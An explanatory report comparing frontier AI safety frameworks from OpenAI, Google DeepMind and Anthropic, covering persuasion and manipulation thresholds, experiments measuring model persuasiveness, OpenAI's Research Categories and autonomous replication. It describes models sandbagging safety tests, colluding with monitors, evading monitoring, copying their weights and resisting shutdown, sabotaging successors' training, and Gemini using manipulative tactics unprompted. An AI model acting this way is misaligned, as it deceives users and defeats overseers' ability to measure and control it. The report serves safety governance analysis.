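The same analysis makes persuasion look like a natural Research Category. OpenAI uses these categories partly for capabilities that need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously, and its own account of its persuasion tests in February fits this description well. OpenAI included nuclear threats, which are also hard to study, but left persuasion out without explaining why.

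OpenAI may have removed persuasion because it did not think persuasion could contribute to severe harm, or because it thought the work was better addressed under its other policies. It said it would continue to study the persuasive and "relational" capabilities of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being. But the framework does not commit OpenAI to developing better persuasion tests or to having the Safety Advisory Group review the findings, as it does for a Research Category.

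The research list still includes two parts of the old category, deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). OpenAI now mentions social engineering under long-range autonomy, where a model carries out an attack without human direction. Deception appears under "undermining safeguards", where a model acts against the controls placed on it. Both entries cover what a model does by itself, not a person using a model to manipulate the public, which was the main concern in 2023.

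### Objections and replies

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made the most detailed case against the removal. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best features of the first framework, partly because similar frameworks at other companies lacked it. He accepts that society and other teams at OpenAI should deal with persuasion at the Medium level. But he argues that if a model reached the old Critical level, where it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, society could not cope even if it knew in advance and tried to prepare. He also thinks OpenAI should not leave the High level to others.

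The best reply is that no published result put a model anywhere near Critical, and that OpenAI can list persuasion again at a later review if this changes. This is a fair defence of the decision as of April 2025, but it relies on OpenAI noticing the change, and the new framework no longer requires the company to test for persuasion and rate its models. The reply also doesn't answer Mowshowitz's view that the whole purpose of such a framework is to track risks long before they become problems.

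Mowshowitz also disputes the idea that people can undo persuasion. He sees the sense in excluding harms that people can deal with once they start. But he argues that people whom a model has persuaded may not want to stop the model, which could also persuade them that it is harmless. He expects this problem to appear well below the old Critical level.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, and many people will never have talked to the model. These protections work as long as the people who decide whether to switch it off have not been persuaded themselves. They are much less reassuring for a model at the old Critical level, because the company's own staff would be among the first to talk to it.

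Mowshowitz's scenario would arguably count as irremediable under OpenAI's own definition, so the disagreement is about what future models will be able to do. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has "mundane and reversible" harms in mind, and he does not expect the harms from persuasion to remain so.

The day after the announcement, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for *Fortune* in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. They reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion before release. OpenAI's own documents remove persuasion from the framework, and with it the requirement to test for it, but they do not rule out testing.

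Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision ignored context. She said persuasion might be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. OpenAI could reply that the framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths, and that the company protects individual users by other means. That reply would work better for her point about children than for her point about authoritarian states, where the target could be a whole population.

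Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called "downgrading deception" a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. He also wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. OpenAI's new research category does cover deception, but only when it is aimed at a model's safeguards. The article contains no evidence of a commercial motive. Under the old rule, persuasion had not stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini or GPT-4.5, though the published ratings can't show whether the company expected it to block later models.

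Goldman and Kahn also quoted a more neutral view from Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe. He described the change as a possible shift from treating persuasion as a core risk to treating it as a matter for society, regulators or OpenAI's usage rules. He said it remained to be seen how this would work in politics.

An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, defended the decision. He thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service, because it is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer and more ambivalent risk than weapons or cyberattacks. Persuasion does have good uses, such as talking people out of conspiracy theories. But the difficulty of testing it is a better reason to do more research than to leave persuasion off the research list.

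*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the company "very untrustworthy on AI safety" but says that dropping persuasion "seems right". Its author was more worried about manipulation and deception than about models changing people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus. This suggests that OpenAI could have split the category as it split model autonomy, dropping ordinary political persuasion and keeping manipulation for further research.

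Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, raised a more general concern with Goldman and Kahn. She said it would be a troubling trend if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their models were "inching up" on it. OpenAI's published persuasion ratings give her concern only limited support. GPT-4o was barely at Medium in August 2024, and GPT-4.5 was still at Medium six months later. But Medium covered such a wide range, and OpenAI changed its tests so much in those months, that the ratings cannot show how much closer its models came to High.

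## How Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, and what experiments on persuasion show

On 22 September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind added a related risk, harmful manipulation, to its own framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* reported both changes. The two companies had similar evidence about what their models could do, but they differed over what counts as the risk and how severe the harm has to be for a framework to cover it.

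### What the new level covers

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework has one Critical Capability Level (CCL) for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" as people interact with it in high-stakes settings Google has identified. The change must also reasonably result in additional expected harm on a severe scale. "Additional" harm is harm beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI. "Expected" harm normally means a harm's size multiplied by its probability, so a small chance of an enormous harm can count.

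Suppose a fraud ring runs a chatbot that poses as a financial adviser. The model behind it may have reached the level if it can reliably persuade large numbers of customers to hand over their savings, but it is well below the level if it only occasionally talks a customer into a bad investment.

Google's wording is narrower than OpenAI's 2023 category, which covered articles as well as conversations. Google's level concerns what happens while people interact with a model, so it does not clearly apply to a model that writes thousands of op-eds for someone else to publish. Google also classes the risk as misuse, in which a person exploits the model's ability. A different part of the framework covers models that escape human control on their own.

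Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains the threat model, starting from *A mechanism-based approach to mitigating harms from persuasive generative AI* (2024). In that paper, El-Sayed and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google DeepMind, divided the harms into two kinds. A process harm occurs when a model bypasses someone's reasoning, for example by frightening them, even if they end up no worse off. An outcome harm is the damage that follows. It can be economic, physical or psychological, or affect a whole society, as when manipulation weakens a democracy.

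The framework covers only outcome harms because it addresses what a model's capabilities could lead to. Google DeepMind then focused on the high-risk domains where its own experts thought a severe outcome was most likely.

The threat model for manipulation is less developed than the one for cyberattacks. For those, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and asked experts to estimate what each stage had cost the attackers. Its account of the manipulation model includes no comparable case studies.

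### Why Google DeepMind added it

Flynn and colleagues briefly justified the new level in their announcement, writing that it put into practice the company's earlier research on how AI manipulation works and that the company would keep investing in ways to measure the risk. They did not cite an incident or a Gemini model that had come close to the level.

When Axios asked how Google DeepMind was limiting the danger, a representative said the company had developed a new suite of evaluations, including studies with human participants. So when Google DeepMind listed the risk, it had a classification of the harms and a way to measure at least some of them. OpenAI also had tests, but it had lost confidence in them by the time it removed persuasion.

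### What happens if a model reaches the level

A model that reaches this level needs safeguards, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and closing abusive accounts. Google also requires a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before Google releases the model externally. The body may consider how widely Google plans to release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and whether a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Google could continue developing the model without a safety case, because the requirement applies only to external release.

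Google also recommends securing the model's weights, because a thief could strip out the safeguards. In version 3.0 it recommended Security Level 2, from a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, which includes access controls, secure storage and detection of suspicious activity. Although Google argued against very costly security for this risk, it recommended the same level as for weapons and cyberattacks.

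Google labels the harmful manipulation level "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially, but the level has the same formal consequences as the other misuse thresholds. It comes with rules for deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable. Version 3.0 also had exploratory levels for misalignment, but Google called those illustrative and attached no such rules to them.

In version 3.1, from April 2026, Google kept the wording and the exploratory label. It raised the recommended security to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It did the same for weapons and cyberattacks. It did not give manipulation a Tracked Capability Level, so a model that could cause significant but not severe harm through manipulation still triggers none of the framework's safeguard requirements.

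*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomes the stronger security but finds that Google could better justify its chosen levels. That criticism applies well to manipulation, since Google does not say how much harm counts as severe.

### How Google DeepMind tests for manipulation

Google DeepMind applied the new level to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. It found that the model was better at manipulating people than a comparison without generative AI, but not significantly better than earlier models. The model did not reach the alert threshold, a lower mark meant to give warning before a model reaches the level.

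*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), published in March, sets out the full method and reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants. Of these, 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health, with a little over 3,000 people in each.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between two fictional funds, one safe and one risky. In health, they chose between two fictional dietary supplements, one of which worked better but had more side effects.

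The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions:

- **No AI.** The participant turned over cards with written arguments that favoured one side.
- **Non-explicit steering.** The participant had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini. The researchers had given the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, but had told it not to deceive the participant or invent facts.
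- **Explicit steering.** The participant had the same kind of conversation, but the researchers had told the model to use specific manipulative tactics.

Afterwards participants gave their view again, and the researchers offered them two chances to act on it. They could first make a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. They could also donate the bonus they had earned for taking part, invest it or spend it on a trial of the supplement. The petitions, charities and investments were not real, but participants learned this only at the end.

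The table gives the share of people who took each action, calculated from the paper's counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who began on the opposite side from the cards or the model.

| Outcome | No AI | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
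| Finance: invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: spent bonus money on a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini had its largest effects in finance. It changed many more minds than the cards did, and more people put their own bonus into the strategy they had chosen. In public policy, it changed minds and won more petition signatures (39% and 40% in the two AI conditions, against 34% with the cards), but the difference in donations was too small to rule out chance. In health, only the version with manipulative instructions got more people to change sides than the cards did, and neither version had a detectable effect on what people did.

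Part of the pattern may come from the cards, which in the health studies took the form of focus-group reviews and were unusually persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues also suggest that Gemini's built-in caution about health made it less engaging, since participants found it more repetitive and less helpful on that topic. In finance, a conversation may have helped people understand the funds better than cards could.

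Results also varied by country, and participants in India differed from those in the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, they were more willing to sign up or commit money, even though fewer of them strengthened their existing views. A company that tested only in the US could therefore misjudge the effect elsewhere.

### Success and attempts are different things

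The study separates efficacy from propensity. Efficacy is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to the model. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. A model that often tried to frighten people but rarely persuaded them would have high propensity and low efficacy.

To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model check the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and blaming an out-group. Gemini used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its replies with explicit steering and 8.8% with non-explicit steering, so it sometimes used them without being instructed to.

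One AI condition produced more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other, but people's beliefs and actions differed little between the two. The researchers compared the conditions on four outcomes in each of three domains. Only three of the twelve comparisons showed a significant difference, all of them in beliefs. None of the six comparisons of what people did showed a significant difference.

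The individual tactics had mixed results too. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and a model might, for instance, turn to guilt when a participant is already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they examined.

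The results are therefore hard to apply to a level defined by "manipulative capabilities". The comparison with the cards shows that a one-sided conversation persuades better than one-sided text, but it doesn't show that manipulation is the reason. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because ordinary arguments may account for some of the change. The condition without manipulative instructions doesn't cleanly test honest persuasion either, because the model was still hiding its goal.

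Efficacy matters more than propensity for Google's level. Someone who wants to misuse a model can instruct it to manipulate, so a low propensity to manipulate without instruction offers little protection. Propensity matters more for ordinary users whom nobody is targeting, and for judging whether a model will refuse a harmful request.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, examines whether models will try to persuade at all. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus tried to persuade almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, but less often on plainly harmful ones. In later tests, newer GPT and Claude models had improved, while Gemini had become worse.

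Google DeepMind's study does not address this problem. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, explains that the study measured general ability to manipulate, and that the company separately tests safeguards on subjects such as terrorism. She also warns that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour outside it. The company plans to extend the work to audio, video and images, and to AI agents.

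Other developers have begun testing for the same risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cybersecurity under the company's own framework.

### What independent experiments found

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) assigned 900 participants to short online debates against either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In some debates, the opponent received basic personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

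With those details, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. The odds that a participant would agree more strongly with their opponent's side were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 than against a human, with a wide plausible range of 26% to 161%. Without the details, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger project and published it in *Science* as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. In three experiments covering 707 political issues, 76,977 people in the UK talked to one of 19 language models. To find out what makes a model persuasive, the researchers varied its size, training and instructions, and the information it had about the person it was talking to.

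Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. These percentages are relative increases in the average change in opinion, not shares of participants who changed their minds. Personalisation and larger models had smaller effects. The most persuasive models filled their conversations with factual claims. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

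The two projects seem to disagree about personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues note similar conflicts in other research and suggest that some may arise because studies define and carry out personalisation differently. How much personal data matters affects who could misuse a model. If it matters a great deal, the main danger comes from groups that hold a lot of it, but almost anyone could misuse a model if good instructions and a stream of confident claims are enough.

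The accuracy result also makes it harder to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues associate rational persuasion with facts and evidence, and they treat misrepresenting information to get around someone's reasoning as a form of manipulation. A model that wins people over with dozens of claims, some of them false, is hard to classify as doing either. Whether it is manipulating people may depend on whether it misrepresents the facts deliberately, which researchers cannot determine by testing people's opinions.

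According to Akbulut and colleagues, AI can be more persuasive than political consultants and people with an incentive to persuade. They cite the *Science* project and a 2026 paper by Schoenegger and colleagues, *When large language models are more persuasive than incentivized humans, and why*.

These are more demanding comparisons than a debate against another participant, and one AI system can hold many such conversations at once.

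### How far the evidence goes

Together these experiments show that AI can change opinions in conversation, sometimes better than skilled people can. They also give some evidence about behaviour, since participants gave away or invested small sums of money, which is harder to dismiss than an opinion rating.

None of the experiments shows harm on the scale that the frameworks describe. To cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses by changing opinions, an operator would have to reach a very large number of people and keep them talking. Their new beliefs would have to last after they heard from friends, journalists and opposing campaigns, and enough of them would have to act on those beliefs in ways that did serious damage.

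Google DeepMind's own figures show that a large change in belief can produce little change in action. Of 1,000 people who opposed a policy, about 310 would change sides after reading the cards, compared with about 460 to 490 after talking to Gemini. Yet the share of participants who donated money rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. Participants were also paid to finish the conversation, whereas someone at home can leave at any time.

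The experiments could also understate the danger. Most of the evidence comes from brief encounters with an unfamiliar chatbot, and people may be much more open to one they have confided in for months. Akbulut and colleagues say they did not study settings such as companionship and romance, and they did not test whole groups of people or the use of AI to write material for influence campaigns. Google DeepMind's study also does not capture repeated exposure or emotional reliance, both of which OpenAI had found in real operations in early 2025.

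Researchers cannot fill this gap just by running a bigger trial, because no ethics board would let them cause severe harm to test whether it is possible. The same is true of biological weapons, where companies also rely on indirect tests, and Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm from weapons "highly uncertain". But a biologist can specify the steps that lead from a pathogen to an outbreak. For manipulation, much of the uncertainty is about how millions of people would react to one another, which is hard to learn from tests on one person at a time.

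The evidence therefore justifies regular testing, but it does not show that any current model could cause severe harm through manipulation. People who accept both conclusions could still disagree about whether the risk belongs on a tracked list.

### Two companies, two decisions

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's decisions look contradictory, but each follows fairly naturally from the company's own rules.

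| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk under consideration | Persuasion in general, including articles and conversations | Manipulation during interactions with a model, in high-stakes contexts |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Harm at "severe scale", with no figure |
| Slow harm that people can correct | Does not qualify for tracking | Can qualify, but counts against very costly security |
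| Immature tests | A risk must be measurable to be tracked | Google DeepMind can list the risk as "exploratory" |

Suppose a group uses a model to manipulate voters and changes the result of a national election, but nobody dies and the economy suffers little. The harm is not severe under OpenAI's definition, but Google DeepMind could count it as severe because its threat model includes damage to democracy.

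The companies would also treat the slow campaign against a vaccine differently. OpenAI might exclude the risk because it can be corrected, while Google would keep it on its list.

The narrower definition also made the risk easier to list. Google DeepMind limited its level to manipulation that results in severe harm, so it could track that risk without treating every persuasive model as a threat.

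Google DeepMind's decision is the better response to the evidence, mainly because it keeps the company testing. A company that doesn't know how dangerous a capability is has good reason to keep measuring it, and OpenAI's framework no longer requires it to measure persuasion. But Google DeepMind gave up little by listing the risk. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold, and because the framework gives no figure for severe harm, outsiders would struggle to show that any model had reached the critical capability level. OpenAI's 2023 category was cruder, but it would have barred the company from releasing a model that still scored High with safeguards in place.

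Google DeepMind's study and the *Science* experiments, both published after OpenAI's decision, strengthen the case for OpenAI to reconsider persuasion, but they would not settle the question under its current criteria. Better experiments can make the risk more measurable and the path to harm more plausible. Even if a model were more persuasive than any political consultant, though, OpenAI could still conclude that the harm would be too small, or too slow and correctable, to track.

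## Research categories and other second lists with lighter duties

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework and created a second list, the Research Categories, for five other capabilities that did not meet its criteria for tracking. Such a list lets a company commit to studying a risk without promising to hold back a model because of it. Google and Anthropic have also created lighter duties for some risks, in quite different ways.

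### The five Research Categories

| Research Category | The capability | OpenAI's "potential response" |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions without human direction that is enough to cause a harm described at a High threshold, such as a cyberattack | If the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, require a safeguards report on misalignment |
| Sandbagging | Performing very differently on safety tests than in real use, which makes the results invalid | Find a way of testing that overcomes the problem, or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score |
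| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources and committing crimes that together cause severe harm | Make this a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Acting against the controls placed on it, for example by colluding with the models that monitor it or planting weaknesses in safeguard code | If the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, require safeguards that hold up against this behavior |
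| Nuclear and radiological | Enabling someone to create a radiological threat, or to obtain a nuclear one or develop it much faster, without detection | Strengthen safeguards, and consider further action, in consultation with the US government |

A capability can belong on this list either because nobody can yet measure it rigorously or because it could weaken the safeguards against a tracked risk without directly causing harm. OpenAI doesn't say which reason applies to which category, but it's easy to tell for most of them.

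Sandbagging can cause harm only indirectly. A model that hides its skill at biology could get a low score, and OpenAI might then release it without the safeguards it needs. A model that undermines safeguards is dangerous for a similar reason. Nuclear weapons would do direct harm, so they must be on the list because they are hard to study. For autonomous replication and long-range autonomy, OpenAI says its threat models are not yet mature enough for the scrutiny Tracked Categories receive.

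Long-range autonomy, which is on the lighter list, arguably qualifies on both grounds. In its cybersecurity entry, OpenAI warns that a model with this capability could compromise the company's ability to track and limit every other risk if it can also get around monitoring or break out of a sandbox (an isolated computing environment).

### What OpenAI promises to do

| | Tracked Category | Research Category |
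|---|---|---|
| Threat model | OpenAI maintains one, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) approves it | OpenAI develops it further |
| Capability thresholds | High and Critical | None |
| Tests | OpenAI runs them before each covered deployment | OpenAI works on better tests but need not run them on each model |
| Safeguards | Required before release at High, and during development at Critical | Only the potential responses |
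| Publication | Results for major deployments, with some redactions | Summaries of findings "where feasible" |
| SAG's role | Assesses each covered model | Receives periodic reviews and may recommend changes |

OpenAI applies its framework to a deployment if the model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that no existing Safeguards Report addresses. Research Categories have no thresholds, so they can't bring a model under the framework. OpenAI also promises to work with outside evaluators when it thinks a deployment warrants deeper testing, but only for tracked capabilities.

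The promise to publish is also weak, because OpenAI sets no schedule or minimum content and decides for itself what is feasible. It could publish nothing about sandbagging for a year without clearly breaking the promise.

OpenAI still commits to more for its research categories than for persuasion, and its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) could recommend moving a research category onto the tracked list. None appears to have moved by December 2026, when version 2 of the framework still seemed to be current.

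Research on these capabilities can also affect a release. Before releasing some models, OpenAI has to argue that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm on its own. One argument it allows is that the model can't act autonomously, and it suggests a test of long-range autonomy as evidence. OpenAI therefore has a practical use for such a test, although a low score would make release easier.

### When the potential responses apply

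Long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards are the only Research Categories whose potential responses depend on a High or Critical rating in a Tracked Category. The response for long-range autonomy would add the most to existing requirements in biology. In its entry for High in biology, OpenAI requires security and safeguards against human misuse but doesn't mention misalignment. At High in cybersecurity, it already requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use.

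If a model rated High in biology could also run a long project unsupervised, OpenAI would need to explain both why a terrorist couldn't use it for an attack and why the model wouldn't pursue one by itself. OpenAI might show that it reliably monitors the model's actions, or that the model has no access to the tools it would need.

Tying the response for undermining safeguards to a High rating makes sense if the rating is correct, because a model that is not dangerous in any tracked area doesn't need the safeguards it might undermine. But a model inclined to work against its controls may also hide its abilities, and OpenAI could then wrongly rate it below High.

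OpenAI's response to sandbagging doesn't depend on a rating, so it avoids this problem. Suppose a score of 60% on a biology test would suggest that a model is at High. The model scores 45%, and its written reasoning shows that it got some answers wrong on purpose. OpenAI could try to get the model to do its best. If that failed, it could estimate the highest score the model might have achieved, perhaps 70%, and proceed as if the model had passed 60%.

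For autonomous replication, OpenAI's only response is to move the category to the tracked list. It would then have to define thresholds and safeguards, and it specifies no interim protection.

### Why OpenAI demoted nuclear and radiological threats

OpenAI justifies the demotion mainly by arguing that building a nuclear weapon is very hard. Basic design information is public, but a working weapon requires much more knowledge and expertise, which is classified. It also requires specialized equipment and fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. OpenAI adds that nobody can fully study the development of these weapons outside a classified setting, because of the resources required and the legal controls on information and equipment.

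The physical barriers are a good reason to worry less about nuclear weapons than about biological ones. A chatbot can explain how a bomb works, but it can't supply plutonium. These barriers limit how much a model would help, but they have little to do with whether anyone can measure that help.

The secrecy makes testing hard, since a company without access to classified knowledge can't easily write the questions or judge the answers. If a model worked out something that governments keep secret, it would be offering help that no search engine could, and its developer might not recognize the answer as dangerous. Government experts could, and OpenAI plans to consult US national security officials on how best to assess these risks.

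OpenAI's reasons apply much less well to radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material, for instance with ordinary explosives, and need neither a chain reaction nor a secret bomb design. OpenAI gives no separate reason for demoting them. It says its nuclear research informs its work on radiological weapons, and that it will prioritize nuclear research because nuclear weapons would probably do much more harm.

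Radiological weapons might have failed OpenAI's severity criterion anyway, though OpenAI didn't make that argument. A device that contaminated a few city blocks would be unlikely to kill thousands of people, but the cleanup and lost business could be very expensive.

OpenAI still builds safeguards to stop its models from helping with high-risk requests about building weapons, and it tests whether the models refuse. These tests are useful, but they don't measure how much a model could help someone who got past the refusal. OpenAI's duty to test a version of the model that almost never refuses doesn't cover nuclear and radiological threats, and no score in this category can now block a release under the framework.

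### Anthropic's narrower weapons thresholds

Ten months later Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its thresholds. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, had set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. METR records that a model reached the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

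In version 3.0, Anthropic kept most of that wording but limited it to chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model that helped science graduates build a radiological device would meet the 2025 threshold but not the 2026 one.

Anthropic gives no reason in the policy for removing nuclear and radiological weapons. When it announced the rewrite, the company discussed slow government action, requirements that one company can't meet alone, and the difficulty of telling whether a model has passed a threshold. None of this explains why it removed those weapons in particular.

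GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have come to see these risks as unlikely to result in catastrophic harm. This guess is plausible for radiological weapons, because Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems, and contaminating a city district would be far less severe. It is plausible for nuclear weapons only if Anthropic thinks AI is unlikely to help anyone get one, which would be close to OpenAI's argument about physical barriers.

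Anthropic may also have changed its policy to match its existing work. In the same announcement, it describes the deployment protections it activated in May 2025 as primarily about chemical and biological weapons.

The omission has lasted through several revisions. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", but version 3.4, from July, still has no threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons. It does have one for AI systems that automate research in sensitive fields such as weapons development, but for now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research.

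Other companies have kept the wider category. In December 2025, six of the twelve policies that METR compared covered all four kinds of weapon. Besides Anthropic's, these were the policies of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

### Anthropic's cyber operations and sabotage risks

Before the rewrite, Anthropic's policy had an intermediate status for a capability the company was watching but had not given a threshold. GovAI points out that the policy described cyber operations as under "active assessment" and did not make them a formal category. Without a threshold, cyber operations could not trigger stronger protections.

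METR nevertheless includes cyber operations among the threats that version 2.2 covered. That is reasonable for a broad comparison, but it makes cyber operations look as firmly listed as biological weapons.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the references to cyber operations, and GovAI found no explanation for that either. Anthropic had not set a threshold for the capability or kept it under formal assessment. Its policy therefore has no equivalent of the cybersecurity threshold that led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's release.

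Anthropic can still examine unlisted risks in its Risk Reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months. In these reports, Anthropic must explain how it chooses which catastrophic risks to assess, and it must cover at least the threats listed in its policy. It could add cyberattacks or nuclear weapons to a report without revising the policy, but the policy doesn't require it to.

The rewrite also added a risk that Anthropic called "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", with fairly light duties attached. It concerns AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets and enough autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. For example, a model used inside an AI company might tamper with the training of its successors.

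Anthropic promises to keep or improve specific protections against non-novel chemical and biological weapons. For sabotage, it plans to describe its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out sabotage, and it expects to meet that standard itself but does not guarantee it. A risk on Anthropic's main list can therefore still bring mostly a duty to report.

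### Google's Tracked Capability Levels

In April 2026, Google introduced a lighter tier, called Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which covers less serious harm rather than less mature research. Flynn and colleagues said TCLs would help the company find and evaluate less extreme risks sooner. Google set one TCL for weapons and another for stealth and situational awareness, and said it might add more.

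A model reaches the weapons level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". Google's Critical Capability Level (CCL) for weapons concerns the same people and the same kind of help, but the additional harm must be severe. Both levels include all four kinds of weapon. A small radiological device might therefore fall under the lower level, and Google's framework would then cover a risk that OpenAI demoted and Anthropic dropped.

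It is hard to be sure because Google gives no figures for either kind of harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI staff member, makes the same complaint but praises the new tier as good practice that other companies should consider.

When a model reaches either TCL, Google develops safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. An internal governance body must find that risk acceptable before a general external release. For stealth and situational awareness, the same rule applies to high-risk internal uses, such as letting the model build security infrastructure or automate AI research. Google also repeats the assessment periodically, and if the risk from internal use is unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

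The duties at a TCL are lighter than those at a CCL. Google needs no safety case, recommends no particular security level and can continue development while it works on the safeguards. It aims to share information with governments when a model at a CCL poses a material, unmitigated risk to public safety, but says nothing similar about TCLs. For stealth, it can also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

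The review argues that the stealth level is too vague because it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached it. Google has to act whenever it "cannot rule out" a serious loss of human control, which is a cautious standard if Google applies it strictly. But the criticism is fair, because outsiders can't check how strictly Google applies the standard without knowing the tests.

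Even so, Google's rule is firmer than OpenAI's for a similar problem. If a model could evade basic monitoring well enough to threaten human control but was not especially dangerous at biology, cyberattacks or AI research, Google's governance body would have to accept the remaining risk before release. OpenAI would class the capability as undermining safeguards, and its potential response for that category would not apply because the model had no High or Critical rating. OpenAI could still delay the release, but its framework would not require it to.

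Despite its place on a lower tier, the stealth level also came with firmer duties than the illustrative misalignment CCLs it replaced.

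## How autonomous replication moved between lists

Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is a model's ability to copy itself, obtain money and computing power, resist shutdown and keep operating without human help. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included it in the first versions of their frameworks, in 2023 and 2024. By the end of April 2025, none of the three still had a replication threshold that required stronger safeguards.

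Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a checkpoint that mainly prompted more testing, Google DeepMind removed its corresponding level, and OpenAI moved the risk to its Research Categories. Meanwhile, models were getting much better at the tasks researchers use to test for autonomous replication.

### The original threat model

The danger starts when a model's weights end up on a computer that its developer does not control. The model might copy them there itself, or a person might steal them or download published weights. The model then gets money through freelance work or fraud and rents servers, where it installs copies of itself. The copies get more money and rent more servers. If a hosting company closes one account, the remaining copies can open others.

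A developer can switch off a model running on its own servers. If the model had replicated elsewhere, people would have to find the copies and persuade many hosting companies to shut them down before the copies could move. Until then, the copies would run without the developer's filters and monitoring.

The three companies differed on who would start autonomous replication. In 2023 Anthropic worried that models might spread and act against their designers' wishes because methods of steering them were imperfect, causing a catastrophe "even if no one deliberately intends to misuse them". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) treated replication as misuse by people. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered both possibilities. It warned that people could run large-scale misuse that adapts and evades shutdown, and said that a model needs autonomy to copy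 out its own weights or acquire resources.

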